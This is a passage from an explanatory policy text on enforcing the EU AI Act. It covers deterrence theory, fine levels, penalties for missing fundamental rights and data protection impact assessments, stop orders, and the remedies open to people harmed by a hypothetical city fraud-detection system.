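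The AI Office's independence is also a concern. The AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, home to most of the largest developers. There is no evidence that these other roles have influenced a case. Such influence would be easier to rule out if the AI Office had to publish its reasons for declining to investigate, rather than give them only to the national authority that requested the investigation.

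The current division of enforcement makes sense for models, and is reasonable for products that a developer builds on its own model, as long as the AI Office answers national requests well before the four-month deadline. It does not help the people scored by the hypothetical city's fraud detector, who depend on their national authority regardless of how many evaluators the AI Office hires.

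## What sanctions change behaviour?

A sanction changes an organisation's behaviour when the organisation expects to lose more from a breach than it gains. The AI Act's highest fines can meet that test for a large company even if authorities punish only a minority of breaches. The penalties for failing to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) are much weaker. The Act sets no fine for most deployers who skip one, and Germany has capped its national fine at €50,000 and exempted public bodies. An order to stop using the system until the assessment is written would probably enforce this duty better than a fine of that size.

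### When does a fine deter?

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that offenders weigh what they stand to gain against what they stand to lose. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a sanction deters if

p × S > G

where p is the chance that the company actually suffers the sanction, S is what the sanction costs it, and G is what it gains from the breach.

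Suppose a company with a turnover of €2 billion gains €10 million by skipping tests that the law requires. A fine of €60 million, or 3 per cent of turnover, deters it if the chance of paying exceeds 10 ÷ 60, or one in six. A fine of €6 million would not deter it even if the authority caught every breach, because the company would still keep €4 million.

A one-in-six chance that a company pays a penalty for a breach is harder to achieve than it sounds, because enforcement can fail at several stages. If an authority detects 40 per cent of breaches, proves 70 per cent of those and wins 60 per cent of the appeals, the chance is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6, or just under 17 per cent, which is barely above one in six.

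The threshold also depends on when the company pays and whether it keeps the gain:

| Sanction for a breach that gains €10 million | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|
| €60 million fine | 17 per cent |
| €60 million fine, paid five years later (at 8 per cent interest) | 24 per cent |
| €60 million fine, and the company loses the gain | 14 per cent |
| €6 million fine | Never deters |
| €6 million fine, and the company loses the gain | 63 per cent |

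Larger fines may not make up for less frequent inspections. In theory, an authority could inspect half as often and fine twice as much, because the expected penalty is the chance of a sanction multiplied by its size. An authority might prefer this because inspectors cost money and fines raise it. But the law caps fines, some companies could not pay them, and a manager who expects to change jobs in two years may not worry about an unlikely fine several years away. Criminologists have also generally found that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, though most of that research is about individuals and applies only loosely to companies with legal departments.

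### How high the AI Act's fines go

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the fines for AI systems, and national authorities or courts impose most of them. Article 101 sets the fines for general-purpose models. Only the Commission can impose these, and it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces both articles as amended in July 2026.

Each maximum is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 99, small and medium-sized companies face whichever is lower. The 2026 amendments gave the same relief to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, except when they engage in a prohibited practice. The table applies these rules to three companies of different sizes:

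| Breach | Maximum | Large company, €2bn turnover | Small mid-cap, €100m turnover | Small company, €4m turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35m or 7 per cent | €140m | €35m | €280,000 |
| Duties listed in Article 99(4), including most duties of providers and deployers | €15m or 3 per cent | €60m | €3m | €120,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority | €7.5m or 1 per cent | €20m | €1m | €40,000 |
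| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models (Article 101) | €15m or 3 per cent | €60m | €15m | €15m |

If the small company in the last column made the city's fraud detector, it might save €150,000 by not testing its autumn update on people with irregular earnings. The highest possible fine for skipping the test is €120,000, so by Becker's condition no fine would deter the company, even though its product scores 40,000 claims a year in this city alone.

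Article 101 has no special rule for small companies, so a start-up with a €4 million turnover that publishes its own general-purpose model could in theory be fined €15 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and would be very unlikely to impose one of nearly four times a company's turnover. But the start-up's maximum fine is still 125 times higher for its model than for a high-risk system.

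These are maximums, and the actual fine will usually be much lower. Under Article 99, authorities should consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate, and what the company gained or saved. They should also consider whether the company reported the breach itself, and whether another authority has already fined it for the same conduct. An authority that takes the gain seriously would start from that figure and increase it to account for the breaches it never discovers. If it catches one in six, a breach worth €10 million would need a fine of more than €60 million, which is above the limit for the company in the example.

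### Penalties by the day

A fine punishes past conduct and gives a company little reason to hurry. The EU's amended AI Act therefore lets the AI Office impose daily penalties on the companies whose AI systems it supervises. Under the new Article 75c, the Office can use these penalties to make a company answer a binding request for information, admit inspectors, carry out a repair or keep a binding commitment.

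The limit is 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. (The clumsy wording could also mean 5 per cent of annual turnover every day, which would bankrupt any company within weeks.) For the company with €2 billion in annual turnover, the limit is about €274,000 a day. If its breach brings in €10 million a year, each day of delay earns it about €27,400, a tenth of the penalty. After 37 days, the penalties would exceed the whole year's gain.

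Daily penalties work well against a company that keeps refusing to comply. Detection is largely not a problem in such cases, because the AI Office already knows which company is refusing, but the penalties do not help against a breach that nobody has noticed. Article 75c does not cover companies that national authorities supervise, including the maker of the fraud detector, so any daily penalty for them would have to come from national law. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties for providers of general-purpose models but does not set a rate.

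### The fine for not writing a FRIA

Article 99(4) lists the duties whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. It includes Article 26, on how deployers monitor and oversee their systems, but not Article 27, on fundamental rights impact assessments. In July 2026 legislators added the duties to share information with a new provider and with companies that use a supplier's components, but still left out Article 27, so the omission was probably not an oversight.

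Member states must set the penalty for breaching Article 27 themselves. Article 99(1) requires it to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", which leaves them wide discretion.

Germany's law (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) sets a maximum fine of €50,000 for a FRIA that is missing, incorrect, incomplete or late. The same maximum applies to a deployer that does not notify the authority of the results, or that concludes its FRIA is out of date and fails to update it promptly. Because this last rule applies only after a deployer has concluded that its FRIA is out of date, it gives deployers a slight incentive not to check.

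Suppose a German bank could save €10,000 in staff time by skipping the FRIA. The €50,000 fine would deter it if the chance of paying exceeded 20 per cent. But an honest assessment might also show that the bank needs two more reviewers at €120,000 a year. Skipping the FRIA would then save the bank far more than €50,000, so the fine would not deter it even if it were certain.

The Bundestag's research service explains that, under a general rule of German law, a fine should exceed the offender's economic gain, and an authority may go above the statutory maximum to achieve this. The rule appears to apply to the €50,000 limit, because the new law excludes it only for the fines that Article 99 itself sets. The authority could then try to recover the reviewers' salaries too, but it would have to show that the bank saved them by skipping the FRIA. The bank could reply that Article 27 would not have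 forced it to hire anyone.

In Ireland, the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) limits the ordinary procedure for fines to breaches listed in Article 99 of the AI Act, which do not include failing to carry out a FRIA. The list of breaches for which the Central Bank can impose the AI Act's fines also omits Article 27, the FRIA requirement, although banks and insurers are the main private organisations that must carry one out. But a separate part of the law lets the national consumer authority fine breaches of Articles 16 to 27, with no maximum for a large company that breaches Article 27.

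Irish inspectors can also serve a notice ordering an organisation to remedy certain breaches, including failure to send the authority the results of a FRIA but not failure to do one. Article 27 requires the deployer to send the results once it has done the assessment, so a bank that never did one could argue that it has nothing to send. An Irish court might well reject that argument, but the law would be easier to enforce if it clearly ruled the argument out.

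The AI Office has wider powers over the few deployers it supervises. Article 75c(4) lets it fine a breach of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)", up to the maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. It can fine a deployer under this power only if the deployer also provided the system or belongs to the provider's corporate group. For example, a large developer might run an online school and mark its exams with a system built on its own model. If the school counts as a public service, the school needs a FRIA, and the AI Office could fine a developer with a €2 billion turnover up to €60 million for not writing one. A private school in Germany that bought a similar system from someone else would risk a fine of €50,000.

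National authorities have one way around the gap, which is to formally ask a deployer for its FRIA and the evidence behind it. A deployer that replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. For a bank with a €2 billion turnover, lying in reply to such a request could cost up to €20 million, 400 times the German maximum for not writing a FRIA. An authority that intends to read FRIAs should request them formally, and perhaps ask separately for the number of false flags.

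### Can an authority fine the city?

Under Article 99(8), each country decides how far authorities may fine public bodies. If the invented city were German, nobody could fine it under the AI Act, even for a prohibited practice. The market surveillance authority would instead report a breach to the body that supervises the city, and would normally have to let that body comment before taking measures itself. The supervisor's comments should describe what it has done about the breach. In an emergency, the authority can act without waiting for them.

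An Irish city could be fined up to €1 million. Suppose its benefits office saves €60,000 a year by not hiring a second reviewer. Leaving aside which authority would handle the case, a 6 per cent chance of a €1 million fine would meet Becker's condition, because the expected fine would equal the saving. This looks like very strong deterrence.

But the condition assumes that whoever decides to break the law also pays the fine. The benefits director does not pay it, and the money may come out of the budget that funds the second reviewer. Under Irish law the fine then goes to the national treasury, so local taxpayers lose money and the claimants get nothing. This makes Germany's exemption easier to defend. However, the exemption relies on the city's supervisor, which may have encouraged the city to buy the system, and the law does not require anyone to publish the supervisor's reply.

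For public bodies, a published finding that names the director and an order to stop using the scores are likely to have more effect than a fine, which moves money between public accounts. Officials also care about losing their reputation, a promotion or a working system. Rutger Groot Wassink ended Amsterdam's Smart Check without any threat of a fine, because he would have had to defend it in public.

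### Fines for missing and poor DPIAs

The GDPR is much clearer. Its Article 83 lists the DPIA among the duties whose breach can cost up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same bank could therefore face very different maximums for related failures:

| Failure by a German bank with a €2 billion turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| No DPIA (GDPR) | €40 million |
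| No proper human oversight (AI Act, Article 26) | €60 million |
| No FRIA (AI Act, Article 27, and German law) | €50,000, or more if the authority can show a larger gain |

In November 2025 Spain's data protection agency fined Aena, the company that runs most Spanish airports, €10,043,002 over facial recognition for passengers. Aena had breached Article 35 of the GDPR, the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment, according to the Majorca Daily Bulletin (2025). The law firm CMS describes the fine as Spain's largest under the GDPR up to that time, slightly more than the €10 million Google had been fined for other breaches. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, ranks it 43rd of 3,042 fines across Europe (*Aena, S.M.E., S.A*).

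Reports differ on whether Aena did no data protection impact assessment (DPIA) or an inadequate one. Enforcement Tracker records that Aena failed to carry out a DPIA before the pilot. Ara's *Record fine levied against Aena for facial recognition at Prat airport* reports that Aena failed to carry out one that met all the legal requirements. If Ara is right, the agency judged the quality of the assessment as well as whether one existed.

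Aena called the case an alleged breach of a "formal obligation", argued that the fine was disproportionate, and said it would go to court. Many organisations probably share its view that a DPIA is a formality. But the duty exists to make a company think before it scans people's faces, which it cannot do afterwards. The fine was also only about 0.2 per cent of Aena's 2024 revenue of nearly €6 billion, a tenth of what the GDPR allows.

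In a second case, Spain fined FC Barcelona €500,000 specifically for a deficient data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The club had collected biometric data in 2023 while updating its register of about 143,000 members, so the fine was about €3.50 per member. PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment* describes the decision as one of Spain's most detailed public rulings on what makes a DPIA deficient.

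Regulators have also fined public bodies. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor, then just under €20,000, after a school used facial recognition to take attendance in a trial with 22 pupils. An inadequate risk assessment was one of several breaches.

These cases show that an authority can examine an assessment, find it inadequate and penalise the organisation responsible. They are weaker evidence that penalties change what other organisations do. Nobody has published a comparison of DPIAs before and after the Aena fine, and an authority learns about a missing assessment only if it investigates. The GDPR does offer a backstop for the AI Act. The fraud detector processes personal data on a large scale, so a private operator that skipped every assessment of such a system would risk the higher GDPR fine, but one that completed a sound DPIA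 and skipped only the FRIA would not.

### From the announcement to the payment

The chance in Becker's condition is the chance that a company actually pays the fine, and large GDPR fines have a poor collection record. Ireland's data protection authority has imposed many of the biggest, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Companies have challenged most of these fines in court, and by the end of 2025 the authority had collected a tiny fraction of the billions of euros it had announced.

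An uncollected fine has some effect. The company spends money on lawyers, explains the case to investors and may change its product to avoid another fine. But it keeps the unpaid money for years, and a court may reduce or cancel the fine.

Ireland's AI law will probably produce similar delays. An independent adjudicator decides the amount, the authority adopts the finding, and the fine takes effect only when the High Court confirms it. These are reasonable protections against an authority that makes a mistake. Orders to stop move much faster under the same law:

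| Irish measure | Time to appeal | During an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition notice, which can ban, recall or even destroy a system | 7 working days | An appeal alone does not suspend it; a court can |
| Contravention notice, which orders an organisation to remedy a breach | 14 working days | It has no effect until a judge confirms it |
| Fine through the ordinary procedure | 28 working days | The company does not have to pay |

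An inspector can make a prohibition notice effective from the moment the organisation receives it. To issue one, the inspector must reasonably suspect a prohibited practice or a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. A missing FRIA would not be enough on its own, but it might be when combined with thirty similar letters from one tenants' association. Anyone who ignores a prohibition or contravention notice without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, and a director can also be personally guilty through consent or wilful neglect.

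### Stopping the system

The Spanish agency fined Aena and confirmed a temporary suspension of its facial recognition until the company carried out a DPIA that complied with the GDPR. Suspension is close to an ideal sanction for breaching a duty to assess. It ends as soon as the organisation does what the law required, and it protects passengers in the meantime. The more valuable the system is, the more the company loses, and the agency doesn't need to estimate the company's gain from the system because the suspension stops it.

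Bans can also last for a fixed time. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced an order that would bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security in its shops. According to the FTC, the software had wrongly matched thousands of customers to suspected shoplifters, and staff had followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. False matches were more common in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy or properly considered the risks before using it. The case was therefore partly about a missing assessment, although no American law specifically required one.

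The order also required Rite Aid to delete the photographs it had collected and any models or algorithms built from them. The FTC had used this remedy in 2021 against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and had trained facial recognition models on users' pictures without proper consent. Requiring companies to delete the models addresses a weakness of ordinary data protection orders, under which a company might erase the photographs but keep the model trained on them.

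| Measure | What the organisation loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market | New customers | Existing customers can go on using their copies |
| Suspension until it completes an assessment | Use of the system for a while | It may write a quick, bland assessment to get the system back |
| Ban on a type of use | Use of any such system for years | It also blocks a better system |
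| Deletion of the model | The product of the unlawful work | Copies are hard to find, and innocent customers may depend on the model |

Deletion works best on a model with one purpose and one owner. A general-purpose model may have cost hundreds of millions of euros to train, and thousands of other companies may have built products on it. Deleting it would punish them as well, so an authority might never order it, and a developer who knows this has less reason to fear the sanction. Ireland's power to destroy an AI product is also of little use if the company has another copy of the software.

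A stop order can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. If the city had automated its payments, an immediate ban could leave 40,000 households without money for rent. An authority would do better to order the city to ignore the harmful part of the system's output and give it a short deadline to replace the rest. Stopping the fraud detector doesn't carry this risk, because payments continue while officials go back to choosing claims for investigation as they did before.

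### From persuasion to a ban

An authority also has to decide which sanction to use first. *Responsive Regulation* (Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, 1992) proposes arranging the regulator's options in a pyramid. Most cases belong at the base, where officials explain the rules and try to persuade the company to comply. If it doesn't, they move up to a warning, then a civil penalty, then prosecution, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. They move back down when it cooperates.

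The argument for starting with persuasion and escalating to penalties assumes that companies have different motives. Some want to obey but have misunderstood the rules, and an authority that punishes them immediately may turn them into opponents. Others will exploit an authority that only uses persuasion. An authority usually can't tell them apart in advance, so it starts gently and watches how the company responds. Persuasion works because both sides know that harsher measures can follow, so having severe powers can make it less necessary to use them.

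For the company that sold the fraud detector, the AI Act offers a fairly complete set of steps. A German city with no FRIA would face a gap in the middle:

| Step | The company, after an untested update | A German city with no FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | An official explains the duty and asks for a test | An official explains the duty and asks for the FRIA |
| Warning | A proposed order, with a deadline to respond | A report to the city's supervisor |
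| Penalty | A fine of up to €120,000 | None |
| Stop | Withdrawal or recall of the update | An order to stop using the scores |

If a public office ignored letters about a missing fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the authority's next step would have to be shutting down the office's software. Many officials would hesitate to do that over a missing document, and a city that expects this has little reason to answer the letters. A national law could add a step in between, a short automatic suspension that starts, for example, 30 days after a formal reminder and ends when the FRIA arrives. Even a small authority could apply it without judging the FRIA's quality, which would still take staff.

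The Commission's preference for "technical compliance dialogues" over formal powers follows the same logic as the pyramid. But Ayres and Braithwaite's approach relies on the regulator and the company dealing with each other repeatedly. A national authority with two AI inspectors may meet a given deployer once in ten years. If the deployer expects that visit to lead only to a polite letter, it can safely put off complying until then. Some first offences are also too serious for persuasion, such as knowingly selling software for making sexual images of children.

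### Fines that are too high, too low or impossible to pay

Companies often argue that heavy fines will deter them from offering useful products, and in some cases they are right. If a breach would do €5 million of harm and the chance of a sanction is one in six, a €30 million fine gives the company an expected fine of €5 million, equal to the harm. A €60 million fine would lead it to spend up to €10 million on preventing €5 million of harm, or to drop the product. This risk grows when the law is vague, because a company can't be sure it is complying.

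This argument is much weaker for the duty to assess. A bank that fears a large fine for a missing FRIA can remove the risk by writing one, which costs little compared with building or buying the system. If the bank overreacts, the worst likely result is a longer document than necessary. A severe fine for a *poor* FRIA would be riskier, since Article 27 barely defines a good one. Authorities could reasonably be strict about missing assessments now and more lenient about quality until the official template and some published decisions clarify the standard.

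Critics of large technology companies make the opposite complaint, that fines have become a cost of doing business. Under Becker's condition, a company that treats fines this way will still obey if the expected fine is larger than the gain. The problem is fines that are small, rare or late, and a small fine may even be worse than none. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment in which six Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have stopped feeling guilty once they could pay. Companies may not respond as parents do, but a large bank could similarly see a €50,000 fine for leaving out a FRIA as a fee.

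Some companies cannot pay large fines. A firm with €500,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so a fine of €5 million deters it no more than one of €500,000. Its owners may also be able to close it and start another. If a fine bankrupted the company behind the fraud detector, the city would be left with the faulty update and nobody to fix it. The authority should therefore secure the repair first and set the fine afterwards, in instalments if necessary.

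Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when the FTC announced its order, which did not include a fine. The company closed its last shops in October 2025, when the ban had more than three years left. A stop order doesn't depend on how much money an organisation has left, and it may be the only effective sanction for a small supplier or a public benefits office.

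## What can the people affected do?

A person harmed by a decision that rests on an AI system can challenge the decision, ask for an explanation, complain to an authority and sometimes claim compensation. The AI Act provides the right to complain and part of the right to an explanation. It does not oblige the authority to act on the complaint, and it creates no right to damages, so the person must rely mostly on older laws about benefits, data protection, discrimination and liability. Two Dutch cases suggest that these laws work best when an organisation or a journalist can see the pattern across many individual decisions.

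### Learning that software was involved

In October 2028, after the faulty update, a woman in the invented city learns by letter that her housing benefit has stopped while the office looks into her claim. She is honest, and the system flagged her because she is paid weekly.

The AI Act's rules for deployers, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, require the city to tell people that it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the notice should describe the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. Neither text requires the city to tell the woman that the system flagged her. A sentence on the application form would probably satisfy the rule, and she may not remember it when the letter arrives.

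Her most urgent step is to object to the decision under national benefits law, which she can do without knowing about the software. She has to show that she was entitled to the money, and her payslips may prove that quickly. Waiting for an explanation first could be a mistake, because the deadline to object may pass before it arrives. In the Netherlands, for example, people normally have six weeks to object to an official decision, while under the GDPR an organisation has a month to answer a request for information, or up to three months if the request is complex.

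### What the city has to explain

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where a law, a contract or the person's explicit consent allows such a decision, that person must have safeguards, normally including a chance to contest it. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

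The city would reply that an official reviewed the flag, so the decision was not automated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument after a bank refused someone a loan. It said that it had only calculated a score and that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

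An official who confirms nearly every flag also draws strongly on the score. The city could argue that the SCHUFA case concerned two separate companies, and that a flag only opens an inquiry. The second argument would be convincing if the woman's payments had continued during the inquiry, but they stopped.

If the city wins that argument, Article 86 of the AI Act covers the decision instead. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation of a decision that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right, so it mainly helps people whose cases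 a human formally decided. The city therefore owes the woman an explanation however it describes its reviewer.

Article 86 excludes AI in critical infrastructure, lets other laws make exceptions, and sets no deadline for answering a request for an explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants official guidelines that would encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and would require those who refuse a request to give reasons within a short, fixed time. Guidelines would help a benefits office that is willing to explain its decisions, but an unwilling one faces only whatever penalty national law provides, because the Act itself sets no fine for breaching Article 86.

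The starting date is also unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not postpone the article. But under those amendments, the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk before then and that people can't yet ask about one.

### Checking the explanation

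An explanation can also be wrong. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check, and the firm went to court, claiming a trade secret. It lost in October 2019, and the judgment became final.

The customer still got nothing more, according to the Court of Justice's later judgment, published by BAILII, a free legal database. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 ruling, decided that the firm had already said enough. The customer sued again, and a court-appointed expert listed what she would need: the data used about her, the formula, the value the firm had given her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the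 six months before and after hers so that she could check all this. She had reason to check, because the information she had received showed very good credit, yet the profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the Viennese court's questions in February 2025, more than five years after the customer first won. It held that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied". Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, because most people could not use it. The court suggested that telling a person how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that the court provided for proceedings behind closed doors where a trade secret is at stake. The organisation gives the disputed material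 to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

For the benefits claimant, a good answer might be: "Your claim scored 71, and we investigate above 60. Weekly pay added 15 points." She could then see that she would have scored 56 if the same income had been paid monthly, and could contest that specific point. She still could not tell that the update had doubled wrongful flags among people like her, because she would need other people's records.

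### Complaining to the market surveillance authority

Article 85 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*) lets any person or organisation complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The complainant need not be a victim, so a tenants' association can complain in its own name. The authority must take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. The article does not require it to investigate, decide or reply by any date.

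The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, had asked for much more. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act contained no complaint procedure. The organisation argued in *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022), a letter to the Commission, that this left enforcement almost entirely to authorities that would probably be too weak for it. The Commission expected each country to need between one and 25 full-time staff. If an authority had no time for a case, nobody else could take it forward. The letter therefore proposed that individuals and organisations representing them should be able to complain, that authorities should have to act within set times, and that complainants should have legal standing, meaning a recognised place in the proceedings. It also proposed a right to take providers and deployers to court.

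| Proposal in the 2022 letter | The final Act |
|---|---|
| A right to complain, for individuals and organisations | Included in Article 85 |
| A duty on authorities to act within set times | Left out |
| Standing for complainants in the procedure | Left out |
| A right to sue a provider or deployer under the Act | Left out |

*The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha, 2025) recounts that the European Parliament pushed for remedies during the negotiations. Smuha doubts that the result will protect people well, because authorities play a secondary role and mostly react to suspected breaches. The legislators' answer, in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, a passage of the preamble, is that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" and that the complaint adds to them.

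One practical reason to leave authorities some freedom is that an office with two inspectors could spend the whole year answering individual letters and never test a system. But the GDPR already gives complainants more than Article 85 does. A data protection authority must investigate a complaint to an appropriate extent and tell the complainant about its progress or outcome within three months, and the complainant can go to court if it does not. A similar rule for AI could require only a short reply saying whether the authority will evaluate the system and why.

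A well-supported complaint can still have legal force indirectly, because it can give the authority sufficient reason to evaluate the system, which Article 79 then obliges it to do. BEUC therefore wants people to request an explanation first and use it to support the complaint. For now, the woman would be wise to send the same letter to the data protection authority as well, because that authority has to answer.

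### Organisations that can act for her

The new version of the software flags about 157 honest claimants on weekly pay each year. If one in twenty complained, the authority would receive about eight letters over the year, each about a different household. Somebody has to put the cases together and obtain the documents.

Article 77 gives this role to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Under the original wording, preserved in Springlex's *Article 77*, they could request the documents that the Act requires for Annex III systems but had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026 they have had to request the documents through that authority, which must respond without undue delay.

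EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, criticises this indirect route, predicting delay and weaker independent oversight, especially of police and migration systems. The concern is reasonable, because an equality body now depends on another office's staff and priorities. In return, the European Union's amending regulation drops the restriction to Annex III systems, covers "information" as well as documents, and requires the two authorities to help each other.

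How much the detour matters depends on the powers an equality body has under other laws. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, a government information page, explains that the supervisory powers of Article 77 bodies must come from national legislation. A body with weak national powers could obtain the city's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) but be able to do little with it. It must also protect confidential material, so it cannot simply pass the file to the claimant. However, EU directives that member states had to implement by June 2026 require equality bodies to have some role in discrimination court cases, although each country can choose whether the bodies sue, represent victims or support them.

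A discrimination case could suit the claimant if, for instance, most people on weekly pay belong to an ethnic minority. Once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, EU equality law requires the city to prove there was none. The results of the market surveillance authority's test of the two versions of the software would be one such fact.

Approved consumer organisations can also sue businesses on behalf of many consumers under the EU's directive on representative actions. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the laws they can enforce this way, and the 2026 amendments made Article 110 apply from 27 July 2026. An organisation could ask a court to stop a bank from using a credit-scoring system that breaks the Act. To win money for the bank's customers, it would also need a law that entitles them to compensation. The directive probably does not help housing benefit claimants, because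 a city that pays benefits is not acting as a business and they are not its customers. Their association would have to use national law.

### Compensation

After eleven weeks the city admits its mistake and pays the woman the missing benefit, €1,650 at €150 a week. She has also paid her landlord €240 in late fees and has spent the autumn afraid of losing her flat. Recovering those losses is harder:

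| Claim | Against whom | What she must prove | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection or appeal under benefits law | The city | She was entitled to the benefit | The benefit, and in some countries interest |
| Article 82 of the GDPR | The city, perhaps also the company | A breach of the GDPR that harmed her | Fees and distress |
| National liability law | The city or the company | Usually fault, harm and a causal link | Depends on the country, especially for purely financial loss |
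| EU product liability law | The company | A defect, harm and a causal link | Injury, including diagnosed psychological illness |

The GDPR claim looks the most promising. If the reviewer merely confirmed the machine's results, the city may have broken Article 22. The Court of Justice has held that a breach alone does not entitle a person to compensation, but that the harm need not meet a minimum level of seriousness.

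The revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for harm that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful or the defect arrived later in an update it controlled. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Its preamble states that purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves make a manufacturer liable, so the woman could not use the directive for her late fees alone. She could use it if a doctor diagnosed her with depression that the episode had caused.

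In that case its rules on evidence would help her considerably. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court must be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not disclose that evidence, or if she shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

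The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing over a provider's or deployer's *fault*. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Some companies had argued that the revised product liability rules made the directive unnecessary. That argument is fair for a robot that injures someone, but much weaker for benefits, credit and recruitment, where the typical harm is lost money or unequal treatment. Even with the directive, the woman would have had to prove fault, and national law would have decided whether she could recover the fees.

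### The assessment as evidence

No general rule prevents a claimant from using a FRIA in court. Her first obstacle is getting the full document, since only a summary is public. She could try a freedom of information request, or ask the court to order the city to produce it, if national law allows this.

The city's FRIA would help her. In it, the city named people with irregular earnings as a group at risk, so it could hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. She could also hold the city to its promise there that an official would review every flag. South Wales Police lost on a similar point, because they had written a mistaken assumption into their data protection assessment.

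The document is weaker evidence about her own case, because a warning that errors may occur does not show that one occurred in October. She would still need her file and the system's logs. The document is also less useful against the company, which did not write it. In a product liability claim, a breach of the company's own duty to manage risks would matter more, because that duty is closer to a product safety requirement.

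If the city wrote no FRIA, she could argue that a proper one would have prevented the harm. This is hard to prove, since Article 27 does not require a deployer to test the system or give up the project. A court might also hold that the article exists for the authority's benefit and gives individuals no claim. If FRIAs begin to appear in lawsuits, lawyers will advise clients to write them cautiously. Courts could reduce the incentive to do so by treating a candid assessment, followed by real precautions, as evidence of care.

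### The SyRI judgment

Dutch campaigners won a case against SyRI (System Risk Indication), a fraud detection system, without proving that it had wronged any particular person. SyRI let public bodies combine data on work, taxes, benefits, housing, debts and much else to find people who might be committing fraud. The authorities used it in neighbourhoods they considered problematic. The government did not notify each person the system reported as a risk, so most could not have known they had anything to challenge.

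A coalition of civil rights groups sued the state, and a trade union joined them. The government refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found the system too opaque to verify and saw a risk that it would discriminate against poorer people and people with a migrant background.

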